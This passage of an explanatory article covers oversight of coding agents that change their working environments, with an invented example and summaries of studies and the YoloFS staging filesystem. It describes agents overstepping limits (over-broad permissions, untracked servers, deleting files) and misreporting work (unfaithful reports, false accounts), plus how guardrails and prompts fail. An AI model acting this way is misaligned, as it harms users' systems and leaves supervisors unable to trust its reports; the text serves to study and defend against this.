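# Oversight of AI agents that build and configure their own working environments

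## What an agent's working environment is and how agents change it

An AI agent is a language model that completes tasks by choosing a series of actions and carrying them out with tools. The most common kind writes software. Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex take an instruction such as "fix the failing tests", then read files, run programs and edit code until the tests pass or a person stops them. They often have to prepare the machine they work on by installing missing software, starting a database, changing a setting or getting access to a data store. The person responsible for the agent usually reads the finished work, but the changes to the machine are harder to see, and many stay in place after the task is over. Overseeing such agents therefore means checking both the finished work and the condition of the systems they worked on.

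### How an agent works

A language model by itself turns text into text. The harness is the program around it: it runs the agent's tool calls, asks for approvals and returns the results to the model. Anthropic puts the division in one line, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe the cycle that joins the two, which runs roughly like this:

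1. A person starts the agent in a folder and types a task. The harness sends the task to the model, along with a description of each tool.
2. The model answers with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs, for instance the shell tool and the command `npm test`.
3. The harness compares the call with its rules. It may show a permission prompt, which is a request that a person approve or deny an action before it runs.
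4. The harness runs the call and gives the result back to the model as text.
5. The model reads the result and issues the next call.

A session, the stretch from launching the agent to finishing the task or closing the program, can contain hundreds of these rounds.

The University of Vermont explains to its users that agents can reach files through built-in tools for reading, searching and editing them, or through the shell, the program that accepts typed commands. Each built-in tool does one thing that the harness can identify, while a shell command can start any program on the machine, and that program can start others. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* tells new users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The model receives only what the program prints, so if an installer rewrites four files and prints "done", the model receives only the word "done".

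An agent can also hand part of its task to a subagent, a second run of a model with its own conversation. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the first agent in Claude Code receives the subagent's final text but not the steps that led to it.

Harnesses usually come with three guardrails. Path rules let the harness allow, refuse or ask about a built-in file operation, depending on where the file is. Command filters compare the text of a shell command with patterns, so that `npm test` can run freely while `git push` cannot. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses a running command can reach. Zhong and colleagues found failures of all three in public reports of lost and leaked files. They also compared six harnesses and found that the defaults differ a good deal. On a user's own computer, Codex turns its sandbox on by default, while Claude Code's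 stays off until someone enables it.

Unusual actions don't always prompt a request for a person's approval. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in an "auto" mode, in which a classifier model reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it labels risky. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a comparable option for Codex. It also distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what an agent is technically able to do, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. An agent can therefore have broad access and rarely need to ask, or the reverse.

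### The layers of a working environment

An agent's working environment is everything its actions depend on or can change: files, installed software, settings, credentials, permissions, running services and cloud resources. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that results about agents only make sense for a whole configured system, which they write as

*S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*),

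where *M* is the model, *H* the harness, *E* the environment and *U* the user or institution that delegates authority. The separation helps, because the same model behaves differently with other tools or other access. But it is tidier than a real disk. A harness reads its permission rules and its list of tools from ordinary files, and an agent that can edit files may be able to edit those. The working environment therefore includes the harness's own settings. OpenAI treats this as a practical matter: by default, Codex can write to a project folder but not to the `.codex` folder inside it that holds its configuration.

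Whether a change outlasts the session depends on which layer the agent changes and whether it runs on the user's own machine or one the vendor hosts.

| Layer | Examples | User's own machine | Vendor's hosted machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files | code, data, documents | stay | stay if the agent saves them to the code repository |
| Packages | libraries, command-line tools | stay until someone removes them | stay if they belong to the saved set-up |
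| Settings | shell startup file, permission rules, tool connections, the agent's notes | stay, and shape later sessions | stay if they are in the repository or the saved set-up |
| Credentials and permissions | keys, tokens, access rights | keys may expire; rights stay until someone revokes them | the same |
| Running services | databases, test servers | can run on after the task | end with the machine |
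| Cloud resources | rented servers, storage | stay until someone deletes them | the same |

Files and packages that an agent adds to a laptop stay there, because nothing removes them. On hosted machines, whether they persist depends on what the vendor saves. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, every cloud session of Claude Code gets a fresh virtual machine and a fresh copy of the code. Packages that Claude installs during a session do not carry over to other sessions, but packages installed by a setup script do, because Anthropic takes a snapshot of the disk after the script runs and starts later sessions from it. Anthropic rebuilds the snapshot after about seven days or when someone changes the script. For Codex, the equivalent copy lasts up to 12 hours, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. On business plans, everyone with access to the environment shares that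 copy, so one person's set-up carries over into colleagues' sessions.

Settings behave less intuitively. Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process, so a variable that the agent exports in one command is gone by the next. But it reads the shell's startup file when a session begins and applies the shortcuts and functions in it to every command that follows. A line added to that file mid-session may therefore do nothing until the next session, and then affect every command in it.

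Approvals, too, last for different lengths of time. If a person answers a prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, writes a rule to a settings file, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. Approval to edit files ends with the session. Claude Code also keeps notes for its own use and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever is smaller, into each new session.

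A credential is a key, password or token that proves to another system who is calling. A permission is what that system then lets the caller do, and it can outlast the credential. Cursor can give its cloud agents a role in a customer's Amazon Web Services account through credentials that expire after an hour, and Cursor renews them when the agent wakes (Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup*). The role and the permissions the customer attached to it remain in the account after the credentials expire. OpenAI goes further for Codex in the cloud and removes configured secrets before the agent starts work. OpenAI warns, however, that agents sharing an environment can reach the same files and credentials.

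Running services mostly don't last long on hosted machines, because Anthropic's snapshots and Cursor's saved "Builds" both preserve the disk but not running processes. On a user's own machine, a background command can keep running after the agent has given its final answer.

Cloud resources are the clearest example of persistence. A rented server is separate from the machine the agent ran on, so closing the session does not affect it. The harness's undo function does not cover it either. Claude Code copies a file before editing it and can restore the copy, but Anthropic states that actions on databases, remote services and deployments have no such checkpoint.

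### How much of the set-up agents do themselves

Judging by vendors' own instructions, agents do much of the work of setting up their environments. Cursor offers two ways to prepare a cloud environment and recommends letting its agent do the work. The user connects a code repository and supplies the secrets needed to run the software. The agent then installs the dependencies and checks that the code runs. Cursor saves the resulting environment, and later agents start from it. Cursor says the whole process takes under ten minutes, and the user can watch in a shared terminal.

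In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the user has no terminal. Claude runs every command on the machine, so a person who wants to start a database or check which version of a tool is present has to ask Claude. This is convenient, but it means a supervisor has to ask the agent being supervised about the machine. In Codex, a set-up phase with internet access installs the dependencies, automatically for projects that use common package managers, and the agent then works offline unless someone has opened the network. The agent has less of the environment to arrange, but this causes problems when a task turns out to need something nobody installed.

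*How we set up our cloud agent environment*, by Hogan and Saripalli, describes a Cursor automation named Cloud Doctor that looks for failures in the environment, identifies their causes and can propose repairs. It also reads the traces of other agents' work to find misleading instructions or slow ways of doing a task, then rewrites the instructions or changes the environment "so the next agent has an easier time." Cloud agents now write more than half of the code changes that Cursor merges into its main repository, up from roughly a tenth the previous December.

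This is one company's report on its own product and code. Product documentation shows what a vendor permits and recommends, and it establishes that changing their own environment is a normal, supported way for agents to work. It doesn't give figures for how often agents install or reconfigure things in ordinary use.

### Output, system state, side effects and supervisors

An agent's output is what it hands in as the result of its task, such as a code change or a report. System state is the condition of the whole working environment at a given moment. A side effect is a change to system state that is not part of the output.

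Side effects in this sense need not be mistakes. Package managers routinely write to folders outside the project, and an agent that could not cause any side effects could not install a missing library. Whether a change is a side effect depends on the task as well as the action. A new server is the output if someone asked for a server, but a side effect if they asked for a bug fix. If the agent fixing the bug mentions the server in its closing summary, the mention is part of the output, but the server is still a side effect, and the summary may not describe it accurately. Zhu and Cai call for people to be able to check important side effects using evidence other than the model's own account.

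Under this definition, an agent that only reads a password causes no side effect, because it changes nothing. The password may still need to be replaced if it has ended up in a conversation or a log.

A supervisor is the person or team responsible for what an agent does. In a small team, one engineer sets the task, answers the permission prompts and pays for the servers. In a larger organisation, those may be three different people, and the supervisor is whichever of them has to answer for the agent. People who are only affected by the agent's actions, such as customers whose data it handled, are not supervisors.

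### An invented example: the reporting job

The following case is invented, though each step in it is something that current agents can do.

A retail company runs a job every night that reads the day's sales files from cloud storage and turns them into a PDF report. The job, written in JavaScript, has failed for three nights because another team moved the sales files to a new folder and changed the date format in their names. An engineer, acting as supervisor, starts an agent on a work laptop with the engineer's own cloud credentials, asks it to repair the job, and goes to a meeting. The agent makes five changes.

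1. **It installs a package.** To inspect the broken reports it installs a PDF tool with npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript. The package contains an install script, a small program that runs during installation, and the script adds a line to the laptop's shell startup file. From then on the command `node`, which runs JavaScript programs, starts a different version that came with the package.
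2. **It adds a tool connection to its own configuration.** The connection lets the agent query the sales database directly. The harness stores it in a file in the engineer's home folder, outside the repository, and loads it again in later sessions.
3. **It widens a storage permission.** The job's account could read only the old folder. It needs to read one new folder. The agent gives it the right to read and write every folder in the store.
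4. **It creates a server by command.** The agent wants to try the repaired job on a full month of sales, so it rents a cloud server with a single typed command and leaves it running. The company normally describes its servers in versioned text files (a practice known as infrastructure as code), and this server appears in none of them.
5. **It hands in a 12-line patch.** The patch corrects the folder and the date format, and it passes the job's tests. It arrives as a pull request, a proposed change to the code that someone reviews before merging it.

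Change 1 requires explicit permission that it would not have needed a year earlier. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm version 12, released in July 2026, stopped running packages' install scripts by default, so someone must now allow them. For a package inside a project, npm records that permission in the project's `package.json` file, where a code reviewer would see it. The agent in the example instead installs the tool for the whole machine. That kind of installation has no project file to write to, so the agent allows the script with a command-line option, which leaves no trace in the repository.

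The patch is the output, and changes 1 to 4 are side effects that outlast the session. A competent engineer might have given the same reason for each change, although the permission in change 3 is much broader than the job needs. The agent installed the package and ran its tests in the same session. With a harness like Claude Code, which reads the startup file only when a session begins, those tests used the old version of `node`, and the new version takes effect the next morning.

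## Why checking an agent's output does not show the state of its system

The engineer in the reporting example comes back from the meeting, reads the 12-line patch, sees that the tests pass and merges it. The review is sound, because the patch is correct. But the engineer wrongly believes that the laptop will start the same version of `node` tomorrow, that the reporting job can read sales files but not overwrite them, and that the company is paying for the same servers as yesterday.

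The general argument behind the example has four premises:

1. A supervisor's decisions rest on beliefs about system state.
2. Output does not determine system state, because many different states can yield the same output.
3. Agents change system state as they work.
4. Some of those changes persist and affect later work.

The conclusion is that supervisors who review only output will come to hold a wrong picture of the system.

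Premise 1 is hard to dispute, because people decide which keys to replace after a leak, or whether it is safe to rerun a failed job, based on what they think is installed, open and running. Premise 3 also needs little defence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of recordings of developers using coding agents on their own projects. The median session contained 59 actions. Many of these only read files, but others edited files, ran programs or deleted things.

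Researchers who test agents already take precautions against the problem in premise 4. Zhong and colleagues started every test run from a fresh set of files so that leftovers from earlier tasks could not distort the results. An ordinary laptop is never reset this way between tasks. False statements can persist as well. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten. The wrong count also went into a status file in the repository and stayed there until the user asked about the sudden jump.

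The premises establish only that a supervisor who reviews output does not know the state of the system. The supervisor becomes mistaken by also making the ordinary assumption that whatever nobody mentioned has stayed the same. The conclusion that the supervisor will be wrong also depends on there being many sessions. Suppose that one session in 25 leaves behind a change that matters and that the supervisor misses, and that sessions are independent. The chance that the supervisor's picture is still right after *n* sessions is then 0.96ⁿ, which is 66% after ten sessions and 13% after fifty. The true rate is unknown, and some stray changes get undone by accident, but at any steady rate the picture becomes less likely to be right until someone inspects the system itself.

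### Two machines that pass the same tests

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, so it needs a harder test. Suppose an agent repairs the reporting job on two rented machines, A and B, with the same patch, and the job's 40 tests pass on both. The agent changes nothing else on machine A. On machine B, it also opens the sales database's network port to the whole internet so that it can query the database from elsewhere. To help with debugging, it schedules a job that copies the sales files to a temporary folder every night, and it never removes that job. The supervisor receives identical patches and test results, although only machine B needs further work. Someone has to close the port, stop the nightly job and delete the copies.

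Test results identify a machine's state only if no two states produce the same results. Forty pass-or-fail tests have 2⁴⁰ possible results, about a trillion, and even a small disk has vastly more possible contents, so some different states must produce the same results. Adding a test for open ports would detect an extra open port but not an extra user account.

Stated this way, premise 2 is close to trivial, and most of the differences it allows, such as a changed timestamp, are harmless. The interesting question is how often an agent completes the task properly but also leaves a change that its supervisor would object to.

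*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured something close to this for 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task had a list of the changes the user's request authorised. A program replayed everything the agent wrote, checked whether the result met the goal, and separately looked for changes outside the list. In one kind of task, the user asked for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and some agents also commented on the company's internal ticket. Among runs on clear requests that met the goal, 4.1% contained an unauthorised change. The figure for all requests was 12.8%, which is too high for present purposes because it includes deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and the scoring automatically counted the goal as met.

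The tasks were deliberately designed with traps, and none involved installing software or configuring a server, so the percentage does not carry over to coding agents. But all of those runs would have passed a check limited to whether the agent met its goal. Unauthorised changes were also about twice as common when the item belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, and servers, accounts and settings have many such links.

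There are good examples for coding agents, but no comparable rate. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but it was of the previous version, and the new one had not started.

### Objections to the argument

Some developers would blame the tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes one who argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, and the specification captured everything the product's designers wanted, "we can treat the source folder as a complete black box." This is a defensible claim about code, and testing can even work for system state. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) demonstrates this with a benchmark of 507 business tasks, such as handling a return for a shop. The scoring program compares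 the final database with a prepared correct version, so it catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated items. This works because the system is closed, someone wrote down the correct end state in advance, and the test examines the state directly. Nobody has written down the correct state of an engineer's laptop, so a test cannot make the same comparison there.

Checking only the output is easier to justify when the agent works in a disposable sandbox, a machine that the vendor deletes afterwards and that only the patch leaves. Deletion removes the files, packages and running programs on that machine, which is a good reason to use one, but it does not undo changes the agent made elsewhere. In the reporting example, it would have removed the altered `node` command and the new tool connection, but not the widened storage permission or the rented server, because those exist in the company's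 cloud account. Nor can it undo messages sent to other people. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, about half of the runs with unauthorised changes had effects visible outside the workspace. Deleting the machine can also destroy evidence. If the patch passed its tests only because of a package the agent had installed, the supervisor finds that out when the job fails somewhere else.

Human engineers have also always opened ports for an afternoon and forgotten about servers, so the problem is not new. But when an engineer configures a machine by hand, at least one responsible person has a roughly correct picture of it, and colleagues can ask that person months later. There may be no such person if an agent did the work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* had no human comparison group, so it does not show whether agents leave more stray changes than engineers do.

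A supervisor could instead ask the agent, which has received the result of every command, can run more commands to check, and will answer as many questions as the supervisor has. But the summaries that agents volunteer are often incomplete or inaccurate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the final report referred to about one action in eleven. A readable summary of 59 actions has to leave out most of them, so the low share is not a fault in itself. However, reports were almost as complete in sessions where developers later had to change the agent's code as in the rest, with a gap of under two percentage points, so a thin report does not signal that the code will need changes. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports against the session records and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Both teams drew on SWE-chat, so their findings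 describe the same body of work. Neither tested direct questions such as "which ports did you open?", which might well get better answers.

Sometimes the agent cannot tell from what it has received whether its action took effect. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) distinguishes in its scoring between an action, its actual effect and what the agent observes, because a reply can be inconclusive whether or not the change took place. For example, a request for a new server may time out after the cloud provider has already created it.

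Asking the agent works better with an independent check. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on a language model, that compares each claim in a report with the session log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. This supports the objection, but only for claims that the agent makes. In the reporting example, an install script added a line to the startup file. That line would appear in neither the report nor the log unless the script happened to print it.

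Better models will probably leave unwanted changes less often. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, which tested 11 models that newer ones have since overtaken, the share of runs with unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. A difference that large suggests that developers can train models to stay within bounds, but being good at the task isn't enough. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, yet DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 24% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Even with better models, people will still need to know about changes that an agent leaves for good reasons, such as a properly limited permission. People also get worse at noticing unwanted changes as those changes become rarer.

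### How people lose track of automated systems

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators call a person's grasp of what a system is doing *situation awareness*. The standard account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, distinguishes three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. On machine B, a supervisor would need to notice the open port, understand that the sales database is behind it, and predict that a stranger will find it. A supervisor who has only the patch fails at the first level because the patch doesn't show the open port.

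Automation weakens situation awareness because people stop watching a machine that rarely fails, receive information passively instead of using it to act, and often get less feedback than when they worked by hand. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this in industrial plants. An operator who controls a process by hand carries a picture of its current state, made up of predictions and decisions about the process rather than raw readings. Operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to form this picture. An operator who only monitors the process doesn't have it, and has to take over in an emergency with minimal information.

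Asking people to watch more closely does little to help. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log fails too, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone who answers permission prompts all afternoon could easily do so without noticing what is in them.

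Bainbridge also observed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to compensate for. An agent does much the same thing when it meets an "access denied" error and widens the permission until the error disappears. The job works again, but the supervisor loses the signal that something about its access was wrong.

Later experiments mostly support this. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict, and for the other half it resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups it missed six of 30 conflicts. The students whose software normally resolved conflicts were slower to fix the ones it missed. An earlier meta-analysis, which Griffiths and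 colleagues summarise, similarly found that as automation increases, routine performance improves and workload falls, but situation awareness and the ability to take over get worse. Some studies have found exceptions. The students could also see every aircraft on the map in front of them, an advantage that an agent's supervisor usually lacks.

Outside the laboratory, the consequences can be severe. *Human control of AI systems* cites the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of the Rio–Paris flight, where operators could not work out why their systems had failed or how to recover.

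The August 2026 position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this research to AI agents. It argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch an agent's errors and that testing before release cannot cover every sequence of actions, so people have to follow the work as it happens. But agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can read them. Users are also trying to get their own work done, and after enough prompts they approve without looking. They also get less practice at the underlying task, and they need that skill to judge the agent. In the paper's phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer." More speculatively, the paper suggests that if developers train models on the approvals of tired users, the models may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that make scrutiny even less likely.

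Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise. That seems right, although it shows only that adapting is harder. The paper's evidence is stronger for automation in general than for agents, where it relies partly on developers' own accounts, including the interviews that Passi and two colleagues carried out at Microsoft.

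Most of the paper's remedies are meant to keep supervisors attentive. Employers could rotate staff, enforce breaks, have people regularly do the task without AI, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Software could ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's. These ideas are sensible, but a rested and sceptical supervisor who has only the patch still can't tell machine A from machine B. The proposal to check an agent's summaries against the raw log of its actions is more relevant here, because it gives the supervisor new information.

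### What developers do in practice

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. All used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The interviewers did not define oversight in advance. They asked what people used agents for, how they worked with them and how they judged the results, and then grouped the answers into four forms of oversight:

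- Control in advance means setting limits before the task, for instance with an instruction file or a list of things the agent must never delete. Some developers put a lot of time into this, while others left the default settings alone.
- Co-planning means drafting a plan with the agent, splitting the work into small pieces or supplying a fragment of the solution.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in. Developers rarely did this, and when they did, they mostly skimmed.
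- Review afterwards was the form they discussed most. They read the changed code, ran tests or had another model judge the result.

The examples of review do not include inspecting the machine. Some people may still do it, but the omission fits the attitude of one participant, who said of the agent's work between plan and result, "I don't care what it does in between." Others were far stricter about code. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on an exact account of how the code worked.

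The developers used four shortcuts to keep review manageable. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, the inference that fails for machines A and B. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when they lacked expertise, as with an unfamiliar library, even though they were least able to spot mistakes then. They also assumed that the agent had followed its plan.

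Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that, in sessions where agents stated a plan, they abandoned 28% of the planned steps on average. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its final report resembled the plan rather than the log. A supervisor who checks the report against the plan may therefore find that they agree even though neither matches what happened. The measure is rough because it compares only the order of six broad types of action and because most reports contain just a few claims.

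Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and the numbers from SWE-chat make that plausible. Their study can't establish how common each shortcut is. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. The researchers started recruiting through professional contacts, and most participants had generous budgets and early access to new tools. The division into four forms also partly reflects the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a task. Participants mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to skip monitoring and kept reviews short. Agents have taken on much longer tasks since the summer of 2025, so the interviews probably understate how much work now goes unmonitored.

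## Changes to files and machines that a command does not reveal

In the reporting example, the agent installed its PDF tool with a one-line command that contained no reference to the shell startup file or `node`. An engineer who had approved the command would have been just as wrong about the laptop's state as the one who went to a meeting.

### A command and its effect

A command is the text an agent sends to the shell. Its effect is whatever has changed afterwards, plus anything a program read or sent while the command ran. The effect depends on both the text and the code and files the command uses when it runs. In change 1, a script written by the package's developers added the extra line to the startup file. The same command could do something else with their next release.

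*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes `make clean && make`, which should delete the products of an earlier build and then build again. The `make` program takes its instructions from a file in the project. In one project those instructions delete a folder of build products, and in another they delete the source code and the repository's history. Anyone who judges only the command's text must give the same answer in both projects and will be wrong in one. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark of risky coding tasks, records changes to the workspace because a safe and an unsafe tool call can look equally plausible.

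Harnesses often do not record what a command changed either. A call to a built-in editing tool contains the change, but a shell command does not. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a shell tool and, in the tool's description, warns the model that the harness does not track which files a command changed and suggests running `git status` to find out.

Undo functions also miss some of these changes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness, OpenDev, whose undo log records edits made with its own tools but not, for example, a file that `npm install` rewrites. The developers therefore added a hidden Git repository that stores a snapshot at each step. Wang and Zheng (2026) report that Claude Code's copies of edited files also leave out changes made by shell commands.

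### What went wrong in 290 public reports

The largest collection of cases comes from Zhong and colleagues, who presented 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files at SOSP 2026, an operating-systems conference. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). They cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61).

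They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits in which someone demonstrated a working attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They first analysed 100 reports by hand and defined the categories. An agent then labelled all 290, including the first 100 as a check, and they reviewed its labels and refined the definitions. The harm figures below cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each row excludes reports where the answer was unknown.

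| Question | Share of reports |
| --- | --- |
| What did the agent do? | wrote over or altered files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | inside the project 58%, system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13% |
| How did the agent react? | carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | at once 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
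| Could the user recover? | easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

42% of the cases involved harm outside the project, where a code reviewer would have no reason to look. One agent was installing a tool connection, much like change 2 in the reporting example, when it corrupted the harness's settings file. It then deleted the file, along with every other connection and its tokens. Another agent was asked to fix a missing header file and removed the whole set of build tools. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user permanently lost something.

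The figure for how often users noticed the harm needs the most care, because people have to notice harm before they can post about it. As an invented example, suppose agents cause 1,000 harmful changes, users notice 300 of them, and one in ten of those users writes a report. That gives 30 reports, all from users who noticed. If security researchers then publish three demonstrations of leaks that a victim would miss, users noticed in 30 of 33 reports, or 91%, even though they noticed only 30% of the harmful changes. The study fits this pattern, since the cases in which the user never noticed came from security researchers and typically involved silent theft of credentials. Someone who discovers a change months later may also not connect it with an agent, and so never report it as something an agent did.

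The recovery figures are probably skewed as well, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in ten seconds. Recordings of ordinary work show much milder problems. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions, including sessions from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 90.5% of them, the only consequence was extra effort or lost trust. The agent damaged something in 1,372 episodes, and the damage was hard to reverse in 11 of those, or under 1%. Five of the 11 involved systems beyond the project. The count of 11 is rough, since the model that assigned severity matched the human labels only 64% of the time, but the share is still far below 40%.

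Tang and colleagues attributed only about 2% of the damage to the environment or its configuration. Such damage may be rare, or developers may seldom notice it during the session, since the study counts only what they objected to in the conversation. If the altered `node` command broke an unrelated program three weeks later, the case would be missing from that data and probably from the 290 public reports too. Neither study can show how often unnoticed changes occur.

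### Why the usual guardrails miss effects

Zhong and colleagues traced each report to one or more causes. The model contributed to 168 of the 290 reports, the harness to 218 and the person reviewing requests to 105. The model's most common failures were pursuing the wrong goal and taking in too much. One agent deleted years of teaching material when its user had asked it to reorganise the folders. The harness figure overstates how often a guardrail failure did damage, because it includes the 83 weaknesses, which are reports of flaws rather than harm.

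The guardrails fail because the text of a command does not reveal all its effects. Path rules do not apply to shell commands. Command filters fail because one command can have many effects and many commands can have the same effect, so no list of patterns is complete. Sandboxes limit effects, but they leave everything inside the boundary exposed, and people turn them off when they block legitimate work. In 130 reports, a fixed policy was either too loose for the task or so strict that people bypassed it.

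Permission prompts display the command, which is often hard to read and sometimes doesn't show what it will do. When asked to replace one word in one file, Codex requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the file afterwards. A short command can be even less informative, since approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever `setup.py` contains. Unhelpful prompts were a factor in 31 reports, and in 80 reports the user had switched to approving everything automatically, often after tiring of prompts.

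### Staging: holding changes until someone accepts them

All these programs have one thing in common, which is that they must go through the filesystem to touch a file. The filesystem is the part of the operating system that stores files and handles each request to read or change them. It receives the actual operation, such as "write to this path", whatever command led to it. Zhong and colleagues therefore built their remedy there. They named it YoloFS, after "YOLO mode", the slang for letting an agent run without prompts. It works like this:

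1. The agent's commands run on top of YoloFS, which presents what looks like the normal disk.
2. When a command changes a file, YoloFS puts the changed version in a separate store and leaves the original alone. If the agent reads the file again, it gets the changed version.
3. YoloFS adds a record of the change to a journal, a file that only ever grows.
4. After each command, YoloFS marks a snapshot in the journal and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
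5. If the agent decides that a change was wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot. The researchers call this "travel".
6. At the end, the supervisor reviews the net changes and commits them to the real disk, aborts the session, or leaves the changes staged for later.

Only the supervisor can commit or abort. The operating system's kernel checks where each request comes from and refuses commit or abort requests from the agent's side.

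The journal has three types of record for changes. S (stage) means a path now holds a particular file from the store, D (delete) means a path is now empty, and R (rename) means a file has moved from one path to another. Each record also includes what was at the path before. Suppose the engineer had run the reporting agent on YoloFS and allowed it to write to the home folder. The install is one command. The agent then repairs the job with a second, which writes the new version to a temporary file and moves it into place, a common way to avoid leaving a half-written file.

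| Operation | Journal record | What was there before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| npm creates the package's own `node` program | S: new path holds stored file 1 | nothing |
| The install script adds a line to `.bashrc`, the startup file | S: `.bashrc` holds stored file 2 | the original `.bashrc` |
| The install ends | P: snapshot | |
| The second command creates `report.tmp` | S: `report.tmp` holds stored file 3 | nothing |
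| It writes the repaired code there | none, since file 3 is already in the store | |
| It renames `report.tmp` to `report.js` | R: stored file 3 moves to `report.js` | stored file 3 at the old path, the original `report.js` at the new one |
| The second command ends | P: snapshot | |

YoloFS prepares the review by replaying the journal and comparing the result with the real disk. The engineer would see one new program, one line added to `.bashrc` and one changed `report.js`. The temporary file does not appear because it existed neither before nor after the session. Replaying only the records up to the first snapshot shows the effect of the install alone, and the "before" entries let a reviewer isolate the effect of any later command without replaying from the start.

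Snapshots stay accurate because YoloFS does not overwrite a stored file from an earlier snapshot. If a third command edited `.bashrc` again, the new version would become stored file 4, and file 2 would remain as it was.

Travelling back restores the whole disk to the chosen snapshot, so returning to a point before the install would remove the repaired job too. The abandoned records stay in the journal, so the agent can go forward again if going back was a mistake, and the supervisor can still inspect what the agent tried and dropped. Committing applies everything still staged, so an engineer who wanted the repair without the startup line would have to get the line removed before committing.

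Reviewing effects is much better than reviewing commands, but the engineer still has to understand the effects. An engineer can see that a line was added to `.bashrc`, but needs some knowledge of how shells find programs to work out that it will switch the version of `node` the next morning.

### Why reading a secret needs a block in advance

Staging works for changes to files because the earlier version can be restored. It cannot undo the reading of a private key, and once the key has left the machine, deleting every local copy does not help.

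YoloFS therefore checks access before it happens. Each path has one of five rules: allow, deny, read only, ask before any access, or ask only before writing. A folder's rule covers everything in it unless something inside has its own rule. When a command triggers an "ask" rule, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the supervisor the path, the operation and the program's name. The supervisor's answer can apply once or become a permanent rule. If no answer comes in time, YoloFS refuses access. The journal records these decisions. The agent cannot change the rules or answer its own requests.

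By default, YoloFS asks before anything touches the home folder. Without the permission assumed in the worked example, the install script's attempt to write to `.bashrc` would have triggered a prompt naming that file. Because the engineer was in a meeting, the request would have timed out, leaving the startup file unchanged. However, harmless requests time out too, so the agent may return an hour later with nothing done.

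The default is looser inside the project, where operations needed no permission in the researchers' tests. A project that keeps passwords in a settings file would therefore need a separate rule for that file.

### Git, versioning filesystems and layered filesystems

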